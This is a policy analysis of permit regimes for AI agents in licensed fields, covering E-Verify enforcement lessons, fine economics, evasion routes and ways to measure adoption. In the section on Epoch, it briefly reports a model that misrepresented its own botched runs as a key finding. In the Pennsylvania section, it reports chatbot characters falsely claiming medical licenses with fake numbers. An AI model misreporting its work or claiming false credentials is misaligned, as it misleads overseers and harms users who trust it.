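How quickly revocation stops an agent depends on how often buyers check the register. Suppose the state learns that a permitted tax agent has been inventing deductions and revokes its registration in the morning. If clients' software checks the register whenever it sends a document, the agent will have lost most of its lawful business by the afternoon. If the software checks only at the time of purchase, the agent can keep working until its contracts run out. Hadfield suggests that software might have to check at every call to a model.

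Revoking a permit immediately can also do harm. A popular agent might be preparing 50,000 tax returns in the week before the filing deadline, and stopping it over a minor fault would hurt more clients than the fault would. The authority should be able to delay revocation or suspend only one kind of work, and should reserve immediate revocation for serious danger.

### What happened when employers had to check workers

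American employers have had to examine new workers' documents since 1986, when Congress made it illegal to knowingly hire someone without permission to work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification* (2016), the unauthorized population fell to about 1.9 million by 1988, as many immigrants gained legal status. By the early 1990s it was larger than before the law. Convincing fake documents had undermined the check. *Employment Effects of State Legislation against the Hiring of Unauthorized Immigrant Workers* (Bohn and Lofstrom, 2012) reports that the government also did little to enforce the penalties.

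The government later built E-Verify, a free online system that compares a new worker's details with federal records. Most private employers can choose whether to use it, but Arizona has required it of all employers since January 2008. The state can suspend the business license of an employer that knowingly hires an unauthorized worker, and revoke it after a second offense.

Many employers ignored the requirement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticizes E-Verify, compared the number of checks with the number of new hires. In the second quarter of 2017, employers checked 59 percent of new hires in Arizona and about 56 percent across the four states that required a check for every hire, and compliance had not improved over the years.

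The share of employers taking part was lower. Using confidential government records, Orrenius, Zavodny and Greer (2020) found in *Who Signs up for E-Verify?* that about 40 percent of Arizona employers had enrolled by late 2015. Large employers, which do more of the hiring, were far more likely to enroll. Ayromloo, Feigenberg and Lubotsky (2020) found in *States Taking the Reins?* that firms with fewer than 20 workers checked under 10 percent of their hires nationwide in 2015, while larger firms checked over 40 percent. State mandates barely changed what small firms did.

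E-Verify also cleared many people it should have stopped. FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010) reports on a government-commissioned evaluation by the research firm Westat, which estimated that the system wrongly cleared about 54 percent of the unauthorized workers it checked in 2007 and 2008, mainly because they used someone else's identity. GAO, the audit office of Congress, also found the system vulnerable to identity theft and employer fraud. Jenks, who urged Congress to make E-Verify mandatory nationwide, testified that it confirmed 97.8 percent of cases almost instantly. That is good evidence that the check is quick, but the figure includes anyone who passed with a stolen identity.

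If employers check 56 percent of new hires and the system catches 46 percent of the unauthorized workers among them, it stops about 26 percent of unauthorized hires. The two figures come from different years. The true share was probably lower, since Orrenius and colleagues found lower enrollment in industries that employ more unauthorized workers.

Arizona's law still seems to have had a large effect. Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael (2014), in *Did the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act Reduce the State's Unauthorized Immigrant Population?*, compared the state with a "synthetic" Arizona, a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its population trends before the law. The share of noncitizen Hispanic residents fell significantly in the real Arizona. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Lessons from the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act* puts the loss at about 92,000 unauthorized immigrants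 of working age, or 17 percent. Bohn and Lofstrom report that prosecutors had brought only three cases by April 2010, so the requirement to check probably mattered more than punishment.

Many of the workers who stayed got around the law by becoming independent contractors, whom it didn't cover. A worker could then keep doing the same job for the same boss. A researcher told Arizona Public Radio (2012) that self-employment roughly doubled in the affected group.

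Ayromloo and colleagues studied several states and found that workers moved from larger firms to smaller ones, where checks were rare. Unlike the Arizona studies, theirs found no sign that unauthorized workers left, partly because it measured changes from the date each law passed instead of the date it took effect. It also found no benefit for native-born workers, which is a reason to doubt that buyer checks on AI agents would protect jobs.

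The Arizona results fit Broughel's answer to the complaint that evaders will always escape. Banks must identify their customers even though some people use fake identities, and Broughel argues that such a regime "is judged on whether it improves behavior at the margin." Arizona's mandate changed behavior a great deal by that measure, though part of the change was people moving into work that was harder to detect.

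### Adapting the check to agents

An agent's credential can be harder to misuse than a worker's papers. Someone can use a stolen Social Security number for years, but a permit system could require an agent to sign every message with a secret key, and the register's operator could cancel a stolen key the same day. A dishonest permit holder could still lend its key to an agent that never took the test.

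The contractor loophole would be even wider for agents. The tax firm's clients buy finished returns and never deal with the agent, so a duty to check agents wouldn't apply to them. The law should apply to the work instead, by requiring every return to carry either a person's license number or an agent's permit number. Clients would check whichever number was on the return, without having to guess whether AI was involved.

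Small clients would probably skip the check if they had to do it by hand, since small employers seldom used E-Verify even though it was free. Accounting software could run the check for them.

The register should also report failed checks to the authority. When Bohn and Lofstrom wrote, E-Verify didn't pass its results to immigration enforcement. If a check on a tax return failed, the authority would know which firm to investigate.

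### How states police AI services now

States currently rely on complaints and lawsuits. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are using existing laws on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising against AI products.

Pennsylvania has gone furthest in using its licensing law. In February 2026 it set up a hotline for reports of chatbots that practice a profession without a license, and a task force to investigate them. By May the task force had 12 employees and the state had received 18 complaints, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

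That month the state sued Character.AI, a role-playing site with more than 20 million monthly users. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, investigators found characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. One gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, under which a court can order a company to stop even if nobody can show an injury. This makes it easier for the state to win, but an order to stop is a weak deterrent because a company that risks nothing worse can keep going until the state sues.

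In June, White, a reporter, tried the same thing on popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five more sites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses, a month after the state had sued over the same behavior. One gave its license number as "12345". Replika and Kindroid, the only two companies that responded, said they don't offer medical services. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed. Agencies would probably learn more by testing products themselves, as White did, than by waiting for complaints, because users who believe a chatbot's claim have no reason to complain.

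Other cases are at an early stage. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Texas has investigated the same company. California's regulator was still considering lawsuits in November.

Most of these cases concern what a chatbot claims to be. An agent that prepares tax returns without calling itself an accountant would leave no such evidence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a private lawsuit that focuses more on the work itself, alleging that OpenAI broke California law because ChatGPT advised a man on treatment for his mental health. If courts accept that argument, a service could break a licensing law without claiming a professional title.

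Licensing agencies can investigate only a small share of the services that might need it. Pennsylvania's task force also has to examine whether license holders are misusing AI. If each of its 12 employees finished one investigation a month, they would complete 144 a year. In a state where 10,000 firms ran agents without permits, each firm would have about a 1.4 percent chance of being investigated in any year.

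### When breaking the rule stops paying

The tax firm's three preparers cost $240,000 a year and its agent costs $40,000, so the firm saves $200,000 a year (S). If p is the chance of a penalty in a given year and F is the fine, the firm's expected annual penalty is p × F. Breaking the rule is no longer profitable once F is at least S / p.

The saving from using an unlicensed agent depends on the firm's legal alternatives. If an agent with a permit would do the same work for $60,000, breaking the rule saves the firm only $20,000, and a fine one-tenth as large is enough to deter it.

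| Situation | Yearly chance of a penalty | Fine needed if no agent has a permit | Fine needed if a permitted agent is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients check and report | 95 percent | $211,000 | $21,000 |
| The state inspects one firm in ten | 10 percent | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Twelve investigators and 10,000 violators | 1.4 percent | $14 million | $1.4 million |
| Arizona's pace of prosecution, with 1,000 violators | 0.13 percent | $156 million | $16 million |

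The top row assumes that each of the firm's 300 clients has only a 1 percent chance of checking the permit and reporting the firm. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. This is the best argument for buyer verification. An unauthorized worker usually has one employer, who may prefer not to check, but an agent that serves hundreds of clients can be reported by any of them. The state must still act on the reports, and clients who deliberately bought the cheapest return won't report the firm.

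The bottom row converts Arizona's three prosecutions over 28 months into a yearly rate. The rate is based on an assumed 1,000 employers breaking the law, because nobody knows the actual number. A larger number would make the rate even lower.

A fine also can't take more than a firm has. Cowen and Pearson cite the economist Steven Shavell's "judgment-proof problem", in which the threat of damages stops growing once the damages exceed a defendant's assets. If the tax firm is worth $1 million, a $14 million fine deters it no more than a $1 million fine does. To deter it, the state would then need at least a 20 percent chance of catching it, or 2 percent if a permitted agent is available.

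Legislatures can also choose what counts as one violation. Utah's disclosure law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If running the agent for a year were a single violation, the fine would never deter a firm that saves $200,000. If each of 300 returns were a violation, the fines could total $750,000, and a 27 percent chance of being fined that amount would be enough to deter the firm.

Suspending a firm's business license can cost it more than a fine. Arvelo and Litan (2013), in *Early Evidence Suggests E-Verify Laws Deter Hiring Of Unauthorized Workers*, examined six states and concluded that strict penalties probably led more employers to comply. But Orrenius and colleagues point out that many employers didn't use E-Verify despite the threat to their licenses, because the state was unlikely to catch them.

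### Agents with no outside client

A furniture maker that uses an agent to prepare its own tax return has no seller to check and no client who might complain. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check the model's registration.

If the permit exists to protect clients, the state can mostly leave the furniture maker alone, since the company bears much of the cost of its own mistakes and the tax authority can audit the return. If the permit exists to protect jobs, this kind of use is a much bigger problem, because a company can replace its own accountants without buying anything from a tax firm. The state would then have to inspect companies' payrolls and software, or rely on employees to report their employers.

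### Private computers and foreign sellers

If the tax firm runs an open-weight model on its own computer, no developer or cloud provider sees the work, and nobody outside the firm can switch the model off. But the firm still has to file the return with the tax authority, which could reject any return without a valid license or permit number. Pharmacies, courts and land registries could do the same for prescriptions, claims and deeds. Marketing copy and business advice don't pass through any such office, so a permit for that work would be very hard to enforce when the agent runs on a private computer.

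Writing a law that covers sellers abroad is easier than enforcing it against them. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey license to consult with patients there by telemedicine. The EU's AI Act likewise covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, and systems whose output people use there. The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents strain this enforcement and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need.

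A foreign software company with no staff or assets in the country risks very little by ignoring a state's permit rule, whereas a New York doctor who ignores New Jersey's rule risks trouble with regulators at home. The state can penalize local businesses that buy from the company, and payment providers can refuse its charges once a court has named it. Individuals who buy for themselves would be harder to penalize, and Hadfield's duty to check models covers only commercial buyers.

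### A signature on an agent's work

The tax firm might keep one licensed preparer to sign everything the agent produces. If the preparer signs 60 business returns in an eight-hour day, they have eight minutes for each, hardly enough time to read it. The firm still saves $120,000 a year after paying the preparer, and every return carries a real license number, so neither the clients nor the tax authority would notice anything wrong.

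An authority could find such cases by comparing the number of signatures with the hours worked. The firm's logs would show how long each return was open and how often the preparer changed anything. Inspectors could also plant errors and count how many the preparer catches, as Utah could do with physicians who approve AI prescriptions.

The preparer is easier to deter than a foreign seller or an anonymous agent, because the authority knows the preparer's name and can revoke a license worth $80,000 a year. But it can revoke the license only if the law defines what a review requires, such as opening the client's records and checking the main figures against them. If the preparer signs without doing that, the law should treat the return as the agent's work and require a permit for it. Otherwise any firm could avoid the permit by hiring one person to sign.

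## Measuring whether sector permits slow the spread of agents

Even if every firm obeyed a permit rule, AI agents could still spread in other ways. Suppose a state requires a permit for AI agents that draft wills, and no company has one yet. People there can still ask a general chatbot to write their wills, and the model behind it will keep improving. Whether the permit has slowed the spread of agents depends on what "spread" means.

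### Four meanings of "spread"

| Meaning | In the example of wills | What a sector permit can do |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Some model can draft a valid will | Very little, unless lost sales lead developers to invest less |
| People can obtain it | The widow can ask a chatbot for a will | Little, because she doesn't buy a will from anyone |
| Firms deploy it | A website sells wills that an agent drafted | A great deal, if the authority can see the sales |
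| It works without supervision | The agent sends wills to clients, and no lawyer reads them first | A great deal, because the permit can require a lawyer's review |

An agent may be able to work alone long before anyone allows it to. A permit controls whether firms allow this, but has little effect on the agent's ability to do so.

Which rows matter most depends on the aim of the regime. A state that wants to protect people from badly drafted wills should look mainly at the last two rows, and one that wants to protect lawyers' jobs should look mainly at deployment. A government worried about capable agents themselves has to look at the first two rows, where a sector permit is weakest.

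### What agents can do now

Agents' general ability is growing fast, mostly in fields that need no license. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and an agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

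In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026. Part of that rise came from a better setup, which included a second agent that criticized the first one's work. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3 percent, according to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026). Architecture is the main field on the Center for AI Safety's list that usually requires a license. Closing medicine and law to agents would have left almost all of these projects open.

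A score of 41.3 percent is far too low for unsupervised work. If a design firm sent the agent's work unchecked to 100 clients, about 59 would get work worse than a professional's, and the firm would have to check all 100 pieces to find out which ones.

Tests on office work support the same conclusion. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, a model gave the systems it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, and the model reported those failures as a key finding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

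Poor work, not a permit requirement, kept these agents out of Epoch's office. Epoch did drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. At least in a small organization that knows AI well, deployment can follow quickly once an agent is good enough.

### Why a gate might slow agents down

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags far behind what the technology can do. If a hospital already takes years to adopt a tool, a permit that takes a year could lengthen the delay, or it could run alongside the hospital's own checks and add almost nothing.

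Sector permits might also slow the development of agents. Developers fund new models with sales revenue and money from investors who expect sales to grow. If law firms, hospitals and schools can't buy agents, developers have less to spend and less reason to train agents for that work.

Supervised rollout also produces safety data that an open launch might not, such as the physicians' reviews in Utah's pilots and the reports of stuck robotaxis in California. This benefit doesn't depend on slowing the spread of agents, and a government could get much of the same data by requiring reports without a permit.

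### Why it might not

The same general-purpose models serve almost every field. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks models on tasks that take a person several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Two general-purpose models from Anthropic lead the ranking, Sonnet 5.5 with 75.5 percent and Opus 5.5 with 73.5 percent. Opus 5.5 also leads a separate accounting test.

Many of the skills an agent needs for legal work, such as reading long documents, keeping track of instructions and noticing when something is missing, are also useful in other work. If every state barred agents from legal work, developers would still improve these skills for customers in software and marketing. Some skills probably depend on experience in the restricted field, such as getting a frightened patient to mention the symptom that matters. A permit requirement is therefore more likely to slow the last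 stage of learning a job than the first.

AI is also getting cheaper and more common. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. People who already have a capable assistant on their phones can use it for legal help even if no law firm deploys one.

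If permits matter, agents should spread more slowly in places and occupations with strict rules, even after allowing for other differences. Otherwise, we would expect people to switch to general chatbots and unofficial tools.

### Robotaxis under strict and light rules

Driverless cars are the best comparison between places because American states have regulated them differently. Arizona had nothing like California's staged permits, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Waymo couldn't charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023.

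The permits probably account for only part of that gap of almost three years. San Francisco's hills, fog and crowded streets are harder for a driverless car than Phoenix's wide, dry roads, so Waymo had reasons to start in Phoenix anyway.

After California let Waymo charge for rides, its paid rides in the state rose from roughly 12,000 in August 2023 to about 700,000 in March 2025. By September 2025, Waymo had counted 127 million driverless miles nationwide. If California's count of 61.5 million covers the same kind of driving, almost half of those miles were in a state with some of the strictest rules. But California also has rich, dense cities and is Waymo's home, which would have helped the service under any rules.

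New York is a better example of a rule that keeps blocking deployment. As of early 2026, state law still required a person at the wheel, so Waymo could test there only with a driver. New Yorkers had no driverless taxis, although the technology kept improving in other states.

Tesla allows a closer comparison because it operated under two sets of rules at the same time. In summer 2025, Texas didn't yet require a state permit, and Tesla carried paying passengers in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla put a person behind the wheel because it didn't have the driverless permit California required. California's rule didn't stop Tesla from offering rides, but it did affect how closely a person supervised the car.

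Evidence from robotaxis probably overstates how much a permit requirement can slow the spread of software agents. Someone in San Francisco couldn't use a robotaxi in Phoenix to get across town, but a Californian can use an agent that runs in Arizona as easily as one that runs next door.

### Licensed workers and AI

Comparisons between occupations are harder to interpret. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations around the end of 2023 and found that 79 percent of software developers had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of financial advisers. Financial advice is regulated and programming mostly isn't, so the gap looks like evidence that rules slow adoption.

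AI use in a sector probably depends more on how much of the work people do on a computer than on whether the work is licensed. In early 2024 the US Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 1.4 percent in both construction and agriculture. Construction has many licensed trades and farming has few, yet both were at the bottom.

Some licensed professions have taken up AI quickly. The share of American physicians who told the American Medical Association they used AI rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. In surveys by the American Bar Association, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11 to 30 percent over the same period.

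These figures count license holders' use of AI as a tool, which a permit regime for agents would usually still allow. Neither high use among physicians nor low use among financial advisers therefore proves whether permits would slow the spread of autonomous agents.

Price is another confounder. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks. A field may have few agents because its work is worth too little per hour, regardless of whether the law requires a permit. Licensed and unlicensed work also differ in pay, education and privacy rules.

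A fairer test would compare the same occupation across states, as Kleiner and Soltas did to study wages. If electricians used agents less for quotes and wiring plans in states that license them than in states that don't, the difference would be harder to attribute to the nature of the work. No such study of AI agents is known.

Official figures also miss unofficial use. In early 2024, Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British family doctors, who had little formal guidance on generative AI. One in five had used it in clinical practice, and more than a quarter of those had used it to suggest a diagnosis. In a similar survey a year later, one in four doctors used it. An authority that counted only the systems a hospital had approved would have missed most of this use.

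### People who ask a chatbot

Many people consult AI about medicine without going through a clinic. In a 2024 survey by KFF, a health policy research group, about one in six American adults said they used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information or advice. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT a health question, and that seven in ten of those conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

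A question about health can be as minor as how much protein is in an egg, so these figures are not a count of medical consultations. People who ask a chatbot may also see a doctor. Still, a permit for clinical agents would not cover most of these conversations unless it also applied to general chatbots.

Legal questions are harder to count. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system had invented. It held more than 500 cases by late 2025, many involving people without a lawyer. The database leaves out filings in which the AI made no mistake or nobody noticed one, so it doesn't measure how often people use AI for legal work. But the cases show that AI legal work reaches courts even when no law firm has deployed an agent.

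ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 because of a privacy dispute, which allowed a rare before-and-after comparison. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Interest in tools to bypass the block rose at the same time.

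Unlike a sector permit, Italy's block covered every use of one product. It also came when few people depended on AI at work. But it shows how early measurements can mislead, because an authority that looked only at the first week would have concluded that the block worked very well.

The evidence supports different answers for different meanings of "spread". Rules have clearly affected where firms run driverless cars and how closely people supervise the cars. There is much less evidence that rules stop people from getting AI help, and almost none that they slow the growth of the underlying capability.

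### What a gate could do to AI sales

The remaining way a sector permit can slow the capability is by reducing revenue from AI sales. Let g be the share of AI sales that comes from gated work, and c the share of those sales that the gate removes. Total sales then fall by g × c. For example, if a fifth of all work is gated, AI sales are proportional to the amount of work, and the gate halves sales for gated work, total sales fall by 0.2 × 0.5, or a tenth.

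| Change to the assumptions | Calculation | Effect on total sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% × 50% | Down 10 percent |
| Gated work brings in 40 percent of AI sales | 40% × 50% | Down 20 percent |
| Half of the lost sales return as tools for license holders | 20% × 25% | Down 5 percent |
| Only one country, with 40 percent of world sales, has the gate | 40% × 20% × 50% | Down 4 percent |
| Clients trust permitted agents more and buy 25 percent more | 20% × 25% | Up 5 percent |

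The assumption that sales follow the amount of work is especially doubtful. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make the best use of the strongest models. Their list includes law, finance and biology but not government, real estate or insurance. If they are right, closing law and finance to agents would cost developers much more revenue than you would expect from those fields' share of work, while closing real estate would cost them less than you would expect from its share.

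Developers may also be short of computing power. They can then sell software companies the capacity that law firms didn't buy, perhaps at a slightly lower price, and total sales may hardly fall.

Even if permits do cut a developer's sales by a tenth, the delay might be short. It would be about eight weeks if AI sales double every year. The effect on investment could be larger, because investors look years ahead and might fear that a permit requirement in one sector will lead to requirements in many more. It could also be smaller, if investors expect the sector to open soon and want to be ready.

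A permit for one occupation in one American state is therefore very unlikely to slow AI development noticeably. Development might slow if several large economies together closed their most profitable fields to agents, but nobody has proposed that in any detail.

### Controls on the model itself

A government can limit who obtains a capability by acting on the model directly, as the United States began doing in 2026. A June executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order says it doesn't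 create one.

The withdrawal affected every occupation at once. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the government's directive as a halt to foreign use. Yet the Center for AI Safety, an American organization, also had to stop testing Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元. Restricting a model can affect uses that no sector permit would cover, including research that measures what agents can do.

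That reach is also the main argument against using it in place of permits. If the government withdraws a model because it is too good at hacking, copywriters and bookkeepers lose it too. Approving a model also doesn't show that a particular company has set it up safely to draft wills.

Anthropic already combines the two approaches. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that need fewer restrictions for beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This is in effect a private permit for two fields, in which the developer controls who can use capabilities the model already has.

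Such controls depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model is about as good as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. If the gap is similar in other work, withholding a closed model might delay wide access by roughly half a year. That delay matters, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between June and November. But the gap could differ between fields, and controls on closed models don't affect weights that are already public.

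Tom Wheeler made a similar objection to licensing large models in a 2024 Brookings piece. When he ran the Federal Communications Commission, it shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expected freely available models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. Open models are far more capable now, which strengthens his comparison, although a large team of agents needs much more computing power than a laptop provides.

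The American arrangements are also hard to judge because so little about them is public. Conner reports that the government hasn't released its framework, so even the range of models it covers is unclear. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a useful basis for regulation but thinks it should have been mandatory. Extending the system to open models would also be difficult. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little legal room to regulate them.

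### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that controlling models is the best way to manage the transition. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than how fast models improve. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on restricting access to models.

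On this view, sector permits affect the part of adoption that determines how fast agents spread. A law firm has to decide who checks the agent's work, what to tell clients and whom to blame for mistakes. A permit can slow those decisions, or speed them up by giving the firm clear rules. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice.

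If they are right, however, slow adoption is weak evidence that a permit works. A hospital that takes four years to change its procedures would have adopted agents slowly with or without a permit.

The evidence that institutions set the pace of adoption is mixed. Danish workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey often named employers' restrictions and a need for training as obstacles, which fits this view well. At Epoch, though, the main obstacle was the quality of the models' work, and the organization automated chart-making soon after a model could do it. The pace may depend on institutions in large hospitals but still on model capability in small offices.

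### What to measure before and after a gate

A regulator can't tell whether a permit slowed the spread of agents unless it knows how fast they were spreading before the permit took effect. It should collect at least one measure for each meaning of "spread".

| Kind of spread | What to measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | The share of realistic tasks that agents complete to a professional's standard | Human graders who don't know who did the work |
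| People can obtain it | The share of residents who asked a chatbot to do the gated work | An anonymous survey, repeated every few months |
| Firms deploy it | The amount of work agents do, including as tools for license holders | Reports from firms and an anonymous survey of their workers |
| It works without supervision | The share of work that reaches clients before a person reviews it, and how often reviewers change it | Deployers' logs, checked with planted errors |

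The regulator should also track errors, prices and waiting times. A permit requirement that halves the number of agents but doubles the wait for a lawyer may leave clients worse off.

Human graders are expensive, but automated ones can be inaccurate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The judge overestimated the scores of two newer models by factors of about 2.3 and 2.9, although it still ranked the models well. Some faults are also easy to miss. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, and a grader would have had to open the 3D file to notice that the actual 3D model was crude.

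Measurement should start well before the government announces the rule, ideally a year earlier. Once firms know when the rule takes effect, some will rush to deploy agents before then and others will stop buying them, and either reaction distorts the baseline.

The regulator also needs a comparison state that doesn't require permits, because AI use is rising almost everywhere. The table uses invented figures for the share of people who got a will in each way during the year.

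| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from a firm's agent, state with a permit rule | 10% | 6% | Down 4 points |
| Bought from a firm's agent, comparison state | 10% | 14% | Up 4 points |
| Written with a chatbot, state with a permit rule | 12% | 20% | Up 8 points |
| Written with a chatbot, comparison state | 12% | 17% | Up 5 points |

Without the rule, sales by firms would probably have risen 4 points instead of falling 4, so the rule reduced them by 8. Chatbot use rose 3 points more than in the comparison state. The rule therefore cut the share of wills written by AI by about 5 points overall, and a regulator that looked only at firms would overstate its effect. The calculation assumes that the two states would have changed alike without the rule, which is more plausible if they had followed similar trends for several years.

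Small surveys won't reliably detect effects of this size. If about 20 percent of people use a chatbot for the task, detecting a 3-point effect by the usual statistical standards requires surveying about 5,600 people in each of the two states before the rule and again after it. Surveys of 500 people each would probably miss a real effect of that size.

Researchers could start with the therapy laws. Rhode Island's restrictions on AI therapy take effect on January 1, 2027, so a survey in December 2026 could record how many residents use chatbots for mental health support beforehand. Some companies may have changed their products early because the legislature announced the rule in advance, but users of general chatbots have had little reason to change their habits so far.
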